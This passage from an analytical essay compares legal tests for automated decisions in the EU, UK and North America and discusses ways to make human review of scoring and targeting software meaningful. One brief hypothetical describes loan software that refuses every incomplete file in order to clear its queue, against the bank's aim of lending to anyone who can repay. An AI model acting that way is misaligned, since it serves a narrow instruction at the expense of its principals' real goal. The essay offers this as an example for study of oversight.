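The first change is one of emphasis. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission wanted the law to state instead that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording could matter in court even if the conditions stayed the same, because the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A text that starts by permitting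 such decisions would give that reading less support.

The second part concerns the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. Suppose a bank wants to refuse loans automatically and says this is necessary for its lending. An applicant could reply that the bank employed loan officers for decades, so automation can't be necessary. Under the proposal, a human's ability to make the decision would no longer stop the bank from automating it.

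The 27 member states negotiate through the Council. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text because it appeared to remove the structural changes to Article 22. The revised text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it seems to keep the clarification about contracts. If so, the member states accepted the more practical change but not the new emphasis.

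The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 keeps its present wording until both institutions approve a change.

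The proposal would change when a lender may automate a refusal, but neither part of it would redefine a decision. SCHUFA's scores would still count as decisions when lenders draw strongly on them.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new wording in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

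The British test therefore depends on what the person contributed to the decision, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depends on how strongly the lender drew on the score. The two will often lead to the same result. An officer who refuses everyone above 10% without opening a file adds nothing meaningful, and her bank also draws strongly on the score. But the British test doesn't obviously help someone in OQ's position, who wants an explanation from the scoring company rather than the lender. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice issued it after Britain had left the EU.

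The answer matters less in Britain, because companies may now automate most significant decisions. The main exceptions involve sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, for which stricter rules apply. Otherwise, the test mostly determines whether an applicant is entitled to the safeguards in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These require the company to tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

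Article 22D also lets a government minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The government could therefore rule out reviews that last a few seconds, or accept them, without passing a new Act.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance on automated decision-making and profiling on 31 March 2026. The law firm Wiggin summarises the draft's test in three questions: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO proposes defining "decision" broadly to cover conclusions and outcomes in general, so rejecting someone at an early stage could count. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* says the consultation on the draft would close on 29 May and responses would inform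 the final version.

In a report on recruitment published the same day, the ICO found employers who believed their software only supported decisions when it was automatically turning applicants down. Employers can easily make this mistake if they think of hiring as a single decision. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) again cited evidence that organisations were inconsistent about meaningful human involvement.

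According to an article on the legal website Chambers, employers can either accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that people are properly involved. The first option is probably more realistic for an employer with 1,000 applicants and one manager. If the manager had to approve 980 rejections in an afternoon, the employer would lose the saving from automation and still not get a meaningful review.

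### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this argument because its duties depend on what a system is for. It lists "high-risk" uses, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing whether people are creditworthy. Developers of these systems have to meet requirements, including ones on data quality, documentation and human oversight, even if a person makes every final decision.

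Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it:

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished,
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person reviews them properly, or
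- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people. This restricts the last item, which seems to write the narrowing view into law and could otherwise cover almost any forecast or shortlist that a supplier described as preparation for a human decision. A program that translates applications or indexes them for searching may qualify, but one that ranks applicants by how well they would do the job can't, because predicting someone's performance at work is profiling. A model that estimates an applicant's risk of default at 14% also profiles the applicant, so it can't qualify either.

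Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. This requires more than a right to reject the output, though legally required review may not work in practice.

Under Article 86, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask whoever made it to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Article 22 doesn't give people this right. Article 86 covers most of the listed high-risk systems and can apply even when a person made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the person played no part.

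Most of these duties have not taken effect. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a plan to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus package in June 2026.

### Replacing, assisting and influencing

Rules in North America differ mainly in how much influence software needs to have before they apply. California has examples at both ends.

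California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties such as telling people about it and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the state's privacy agency removed this.

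These conditions are clear enough to apply to the three officers who each overrode four of 100 recommendations. Mara meets them all. Tom fails the second because he never opened a file. Ines probably passes, although having to justify each override in writing led her to sign 16 decisions she thought were wrong. A lawyer could argue that this requirement limited her authority, but this isn't clear from the regulations.

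California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, are much broader. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. In September 2026, the state also passed a law on firing by AI alone.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, used a test based on influence. It covered systems that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one, meaning that their output assists in making the decision and is capable of altering its outcome. This test is easier to meet than "draws strongly" because the output only has to be capable of changing the outcome. Legislators began revising the Act before it took effect, and in 2025 they postponed its start to June 2026.

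Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, has covered any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers since 2019. The duties increase with the effect on the people concerned, and departments don't need to settle whether a system assists or replaces human judgment. Under the 2019 version, software could make low-impact decisions without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision if the impact was high.

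### What judges have said about scores and software

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a case in which a risk score had informed a human judge's sentencing decision. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The trial judge mentioned Loomis's high risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

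The court ruled against him. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and they must receive written warnings about the program's limits. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it.

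The requirement of independent reasons resembles the test of changing the score while leaving the file alone, because under both, what matters is whether the sentence would stand without the score. But the evidence for this comes from the judge's own account. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but a judge who had been swayed without noticing would say the same thing, and almost any criminal file contains enough to justify a range of sentences.

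*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' systems run by the software company Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that, if Mobley's claims were true, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She added that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could "gut" discrimination law. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other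 applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

Workday's defence resembled SCHUFA's, and neither court found it sufficient. But under the American judge's reasoning, Workday and an employer could both be responsible for the same rejection. She did not need to find that the software had made the final decision or that no human was involved.

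### One shortlist under nine tests

In the earlier hiring example, a system rejects 980 applicants and a manager picks one person from the shortlist of 20 that remain. Suppose that a supplier built the system, that it ranks applicants by predicted job performance, and that the manager sees the scores beside the 20 names. The table treats each test as if it applied to this employer, although Canada's covers only federal departments and *Loomis* is about criminal sentences.

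| Test | The 980 whom the system rejected | The 20 whose files the manager read |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | Automated decisions, unlawful unless an exception applies | Human decisions, unless she draws strongly on the scores |
| UK Article 22A | Automated decisions, lawful with safeguards in most cases | Human decisions, if her involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system | High-risk system |
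| California privacy rules | Covered | Not covered, if she meets the three conditions |
| California employment rules | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's Act, as passed in 2024 | Covered | Covered, if the scores could change her choice |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered |
| *Loomis*, by analogy | Not allowed, because the score alone settles the result | Allowed, if she has independent reasons |
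| *Mobley v. Workday* | Supplier may be liable for discrimination | Supplier may be liable for discrimination |

The tests give far more consistent results for the 980 rejected applicants than for the other 20. Nobody read the rejected applications, so under any test applied to individual applicants, software turned them down. An employer could avoid this result only by persuading a court that the only decision was whom to hire, and that the manager made it. That argument is weak under the GDPR, whose preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers.

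The laws treat the 20 differently mostly because they attach different consequences to the answer. If a law prohibits automated decisions or lets people opt out of them, a broad definition would restrict every manager who looks at a score. Such laws therefore tend to apply only when no person is really involved. A law that requires documentation, or forbids discrimination that was already illegal, can cover assisted decisions without restricting them as much. SCHUFA is an exception. The court read "decision" broadly, even though a prohibition followed, because OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

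Putting a person in charge of the rejections might change little. Suppose the system rejects nobody and shows the manager all 1,000 applicants in order of their scores. She reads the top 20 files and rejects the rest with one click. She could have opened any file, but she took no meaningful part in the 980 rejections, and she drew strongly on the ranking when she decided where to stop reading. The GDPR, the British test and the California privacy rules would probably all treat those applicants the same way as if the system had rejected them.

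Changing the filter has a greater effect. Suppose it removes 980 people because they lack a licence that the job legally requires. Checking for a licence involves no prediction, so the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks might now apply. The supplier would also have a better defence against a claim like Mobley's, because its software would only be applying the employer's criterion. But Article 22 doesn't require a forecast, so it could still cover the rejections, and an applicant whose licence the software misread would still need a person to correct the mistake.

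## Oversight that keeps the decision with a human

Laws on human involvement mostly describe who must be involved, such as someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Whether that person really decides also depends on how her employer organises the work and what the software shows her.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs five things to be the one who decides:

- She can depart from the output without a penalty.
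- She has time to examine the case.
- She knows, or can find out, something relevant that the system didn't use.
- She is competent to judge the case and recognise a bad output.
- She has a valuation of her own.

Even a mild penalty can deter people from disagreeing with a recommendation. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader warns that oversight becomes "ceremonial" if managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. Ines, the loan officer who signed 16 decisions she thought were wrong, faced this requirement. Her bank could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the officer agreed with the software, so that agreeing would take as much effort as disagreeing.

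Information and competence are harder to supply. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that organisations usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. An officer with no extra information is badly placed to catch the software's mistakes, however conscientious she is. Competence can also fade. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on tools that give direct answers, and this made them worse at noticing even obvious errors.

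A loan officer who hasn't judged for herself how much risk is acceptable can still check whether 14% is the right figure. But if she never asks whether 14% is too high, she is only checking the forecast, and someone else is making the loan decision.

### Minutes per case

Time is the easiest condition to check from outside. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break has 9.6 minutes per case if she has 50 cases, and about 58 seconds if she has 500.

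Whether 58 seconds is enough depends on the file. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that experienced loan specialists spent an average of 42.6 seconds on an application that contained only eight figures, such as age and income, and a simple signal from an AI. At that speed, a reviewer with 500 cases would have about 15 seconds per case left for anything else. A ten-minute call to confirm an applicant's new job would use up the time for ten other applications.

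She could divide her day unequally, spending 20 seconds on each of 450 files and 6.6 minutes on each of the other 50. This works if she can tell in 20 seconds which files need attention. If the software picks the 50 for her, it also controls which mistakes she could find.

A regulator could use the time a proper review takes to work out how many reviewers a company needs. If a review takes eight minutes, one person can do 60 in an eight-hour day, so a company with 500 cases a day needs at least nine reviewers. A company that employs one reviewer for all 500 can't be reviewing most of them properly.

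The American armed forces face the same problem with more at stake. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software intended to speed up the choice of targets. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

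Suppose an army's software proposes a building as a target every ten seconds, and two analysts need 20 minutes to confirm that the software has identified it correctly. The software produces 360 proposals an hour and each pair of analysts can check three, so the army would need 120 pairs to keep up.

When analysts fall behind, the effect on a strike depends on their role. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and future systems in which AI would initiate them while a human monitors. A slow check delays a strike that a person has to initiate, but if she only monitors, the strike may go ahead before she has finished checking. A Pentagon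 official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

Reviewers also need information that the software didn't use. The doctrine was revised within weeks of the Pentagon announcing an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Whatever part software played in it, a reviewer with a few seconds and the same images as the software would be unlikely to discover that a building beside a base was a school.

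Speed can matter enough to justify less review. Automated air defences already fire without human intervention, within limits that people set beforehand, because an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to decide. But a strike on a building can usually wait 20 minutes for review. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries can't keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments will remain human. This seems better than leaving the choice to commanders under fire, who will find it hardest to slow down.

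### Judging the case before seeing the forecast

Having people record their own judgment before they see a forecast can keep the forecast from replacing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people online in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

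Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often participants found the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs meant to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
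| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, though people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy didn't improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants' accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, so they apparently also rejected some good suggestions.

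Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their results don't show that answering first works better than waiting. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Dreyfuss and Hoong also varied whether loan specialists gave an estimate before seeing the AI's signal, and the early estimate made no systematic difference to the specialists' decisions. But the specialists skipped it in only about a tenth of cases, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

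A better reason to record first judgments may be that they show an employer what its reviewers think. Mara and Ines had the same override rate, but their first judgments would have shown that Ines disagreed with the software far more often. The bank could also check which loans were repaid to learn whose disagreements were worth listening to.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job alone before she gets any help. With 500 files a day, she would probably write down the first answer that came to mind.

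### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision-support software resembles Bluster, and proposes "evaluative AI", which works like Prudence. It lets the user choose which options to examine and doesn't recommend any of them.

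A loan officer inclined to refuse could ask the program for the evidence on both sides. It might show that the applicant missed two payments last year, but that both were in the month she changed banks. The officer could then ask about lending half the sum.

Some systems measure each piece of evidence by its "weight", the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. With base-two logarithms, a symptom four times as common in patients who get worse as in those who don't has a weight of +2, and a test result half as common has a weight of −1. If the symptom and test result are independent within each group of patients, their weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds that a patient will get worse. This would raise a 6% risk (odds of 6 to 94) to about 11% (12 to 94). The doctor can see how much each piece of evidence changed the estimate,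 and disregard the symptom if she knows it has another cause.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system based on weights of evidence. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given recommendations or only explanations. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject the AI's prediction when it was right.

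This approach takes more effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, says that people may prefer the easier option and that the approach is better suited to experts making serious decisions. Miller also intends it for infrequent decisions that allow time to explore, so it could suit a reviewer with 50 cases but probably not one with 500.

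The program's designers still have influence, because they decide what counts as evidence and how to present it. A program that listed six minor points against lending and one major point in favour might mislead a hurried reader even if all seven were accurate.

### Showing less of the score

Dreyfuss and Hoong took nearly the opposite approach by simplifying the AI's output. In their study, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience each judged 50 real loan applications after a practice round. An AI had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Depending on the round, specialists saw no estimate, the full estimate, or only whether it was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

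| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full estimate | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

An example shows how people can do better with less information. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, a specialist who wants as many correct decisions as possible should approve her. But if he sees the figure, he might refuse because 55% sounds little better than a coin toss. If he knows only that her chance is above 50%, he can't distinguish her from someone at 95%, and is more likely to approve both.

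The 50% cut-off worked because participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal. Both kinds of mistake therefore cost them the same, so "above 50%" effectively meant "approve". A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it gains from a repayment needs at least a 90% chance of repayment to break even, and its officers could not tell from "above 50%" whether an applicant met that standard.

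Coarsening can therefore improve decisions when the designer knows what the user values, but the user then finds it harder to apply different values. It also improved accuracy here by bringing people's choices closer to the AI's. Following the AI every time would have been right in 82% of cases, because the AI had seen everything the specialists had. Moving people toward the AI's choices is useful for a bank that must have a person sign each loan, but it does little to keep the decision with that person.

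### Forecasts for several options

A reviewer can also use more information if it concerns the choice she faces. A screen that shows only a 14% risk for the requested loan suggests two options. The first lender's officer might see more if the program gave forecasts for others, as in this invented example:

| Option | Risk of default | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
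| Lend in full | 14% | 200 | 1,800 | −80 |
| Lend half, over two years | 5% | 60 | 900 | +12 |
| Lend in full with a guarantor | 14% | 200 | 600 | +88 |
| Refuse | – | – | – | 0 |

With only the first and last rows, she should refuse the loan, but with all four, she should ask for a guarantor. The applicant may then get the loan even though the software is no more accurate.

The extra rows are only as reliable as the data behind them. If few past borrowers had guarantors, or if only unusually careful borrowers could find one, the program's forecast of a guarantor's effect may be wrong. The officer should also be able to add a row, because otherwise whoever wrote the list decides which options she sees.

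### Reading what the system rejected

These displays don't help with cases that never reach the reviewer. An employer whose system rejects 980 of 1,000 applicants can have someone read a random sample of the 980. If the employer mixes in shortlisted files and removes the scores, the reader won't know which applicants the system rejected.

Small samples can miss a lot. Suppose she spends a full working day reading 50 of the 980 files, at 9.6 minutes each, and finds nobody she would have interviewed. At the usual 95% confidence level, the pile could still contain about 55 people worth interviewing. Reading a sample can show that a filter is bad, but the other 930 applicants still don't get a human decision.

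A bank has a harder task because reading a refused application doesn't show whether the person would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the first lender made 100 such loans at a true risk of 14%, it would expect to lose 8,000 in total. The default rate it saw would probably be between 7% and 21%, too wide a range to show whether these applicants belong above its 10% cut-off. With 1,000 loans, the range would narrow to about 12% to 16%, but the expected loss would rise to 80,000. That could still be cheap for a bank that uses its model to refuse tens of thousands of people a year. The loans could also harm borrowers, because some will default and damage their credit.

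### Planting altered scores

An employer can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally changing a score without changing the file. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether people can still detect a model's failures after long use.

The time this takes to produce an answer depends on the reviewer's workload. If one case in 100 has an altered score, a reviewer who handles 500 cases a day will see 20 altered scores in four working days, while a reviewer who handles 50 a day will need 40 working days to see as many.

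The employer has to intercept each planted case before anyone acts on it, or a real applicant could lose a loan because of a test. Staff should know that the tests happen but not which cases are planted. Some will resent the tests, and an employer who punishes every miss may teach staff to reject anything that looks unusual. An altered score is a poor test if it is plausible given everything in the file, because following it is then reasonable.

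### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer who signs a decision without enough time or information can still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The "moral crumple zone" is the nearest human operator, who protects the technological system by taking the blame for something they had little control over.

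One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, which made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters whose blockage started the accident. She sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which 228 people died after the pilots lost control of a highly automated aircraft.

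She argues that blaming only the operators hides the role of the designers and managers who shaped what the operators could see and do, though she doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

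The loan officer who has 58 seconds per file is in much the same position. If a newspaper reports that the bank refused a loan to someone who could clearly afford it, the bank can say that an officer reviewed the case. People should be held responsible according to how much control they had, so the manager who gave her 500 files a day is more responsible than she is.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

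Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise the reviewer's discretion, and others require the reviewer to be meaningfully involved.

He argues that none of these offers reliable protection. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. People with real discretion tend to use it badly. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often override recommendations to release defendants. Rules on meaningful involvement usually require reviewers to understand the system, but explanations can make people trust the system more even when it is wrong.

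Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. His example is the Wisconsin court that allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, so the court should have asked whether this one was good enough to influence sentences. Even perfect reviewers would not solve this problem, because a tool can be unjust when it works as intended, and good oversight would make such a tool easier to defend.

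His conclusion about reviewers is probably too sweeping. He accepts that hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their software's errors, and the later trial by Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries among children when social workers could see a score. But that trial also supports his main proposal, that agencies should have to show that oversight works before relying on it.

### Public control of targets and thresholds

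Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to publish a report explaining why the decisions suit an algorithm, showing that the algorithm is trustworthy, and providing evidence, including from experiments, that people can use it well. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

This would give people a say over choices that a reviewer of individual cases never sees, such as what the software predicts and where the cut-off lies. They need to know the consequences to choose well. "We investigate families with scores of 18 or more" tells residents almost nothing. An agency could instead publish figures like these, which are invented:

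| Cut-off | Families investigated, per 1,000 reports | Children at serious risk whom the agency finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 150 | 60 |
| 15 | 300 | 80 |

Residents could then debate whether finding 20 more children justifies investigating 150 more families. They could also object that the software predicts which children will enter foster care, not which children are at serious risk.

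Public review is slow, and the families most likely to face investigation may be a small minority at the meeting. It also can't detect when the software has misread one family's records. But it shows the valuation to the people it affects, which a warning on a caseworker's screen can't do.

### Control without approving each case

If people have chosen the target and the threshold carefully, they may keep control without reviewing every case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two conditions for this, both of which a system must meet:

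- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each case. The relevant reasons can come from a designer or legislator instead of the person operating the system. A filter that rejects applicants who lack a legally required licence could meet both conditions if it reads licences correctly and a manager understands what it does.

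The 14% model might not track what the bank cares about, which is whether the applicant can repay. It doesn't if it treats a year of maternity leave like a year of unemployment. Changing the file while keeping the score the same tests whether an officer responds to reasons. Tracking requires the whole system to respond to them.

Having a person approve each case is also not enough for control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that involving a person doesn't guarantee that she is effective, particularly if the system works much faster and on a much larger scale than she can. It is also not enough for the system to obey. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track someone's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. For example, software told to clear a queue of loan applications by evening might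 refuse every incomplete file, though the bank wants to lend to anyone who can repay.

For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a person must always approve each attack shortly before it happens. But they side with the critics about the robotic weapons of the time. They think these weapons would fail the tracking condition in an unpredictable environment because the weapons couldn't reliably tell a civilian from a fighter.

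Their two conditions are a good test of whether people control a system and can answer for it, but a bank could meet both without anyone considering a particular applicant. Meeting them also doesn't make a system good, because people can keep full control of a system that serves a bad purpose.

### What overrides cost

Supporters of Meehl's view that formulas predict at least as well as experts would ask why people should ever depart from forecasts. The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study were right about 70% of the time when given the full estimate, while the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. Over 500 applications, the specialists would make about 60 more mistakes than the AI.

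When there are two possible answers, the effect of overrides on accuracy is easy to calculate. If a reviewer overrides a share d of cases and is right in a share r of those, accuracy changes by

d × (2r − 1)

A doctor who overrides a program on 100 of 1,000 patients and is right about 40 of them makes 20 more wrong decisions than the program would have made alone, which lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Some of those patients could die. She improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of her overrides.

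But counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that sending home a patient who then gets worse is ten times as bad as keeping someone in hospital unnecessarily. An override that keeps a patient in is worthwhile if it is right more than one time in 11, while an override that sends a patient home has to be right more than ten times in 11. A doctor who keeps 50 patients in against the program's advice and is right about only ten looks inaccurate, but by this valuation she has done more good than harm.

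If the program's cut-off already reflects that valuation, this defence mostly fails, because the program would have recommended keeping patients in whenever a modest risk justified it. She then needs to base her overrides on information the program doesn't have. A patient's own wishes can also justify an override, but judging overrides by which patients got worse would wrongly treat that as a mistake.

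Meehl's followers and Green rely on similar evidence that people override algorithms badly, but they draw different conclusions. Meehl's followers want people to obey the better predictor. Green says an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. They could agree about a well-tested program with a narrow task, where asking people to intervene more often would probably do harm.

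### When to leave cases to a rule

Green suggests dividing the work according to how much a decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

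How much discretion a decision needs is partly a value judgment. A bank may see a loan as a simple question of repayment, while an applicant whose business failed during an illness may think a person should decide her case. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that American lenders use software to handle many credit card and car loan applications with little human oversight, while people still make the final decision on mortgages and other large loans.

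People can reasonably set a rule and apply it without reviewing each case when they broadly agree on the aim, trials show that the rule serves that aim, and reviewers seldom have information that the software lacks. Mistakes should also be easy to discover and reverse. Blocking a suspicious card payment meets these conditions because the customer finds out at once and can confirm the payment by phone, but a strike on a building doesn't because nobody can reverse it.

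Many institutions could use a rule for most cases and spend their reviewers' time on the rest. A bank with 500 applications might let the rule decide 450 and give an officer 9.6 minutes for each of the other 50. A new fact is most likely to change the decision for the 50 applicants closest to the cut-off, but a wrong decision there usually loses the bank little, since lending and refusing have nearly the same expected value. The worst mistakes may be among applicants to whom the model gives a confident but wrong score, perhaps because it used the record of someone else with the same name.

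So the officer's 50 cases should include some chosen at random and some whose applicants have asked for a review. Appeals bring in information that the model lacks, though Green warns that many people don't know they can appeal or don't have the time. The bank can make appealing easier by having the refusal letter give the main reasons and name someone with the power to change the decision.
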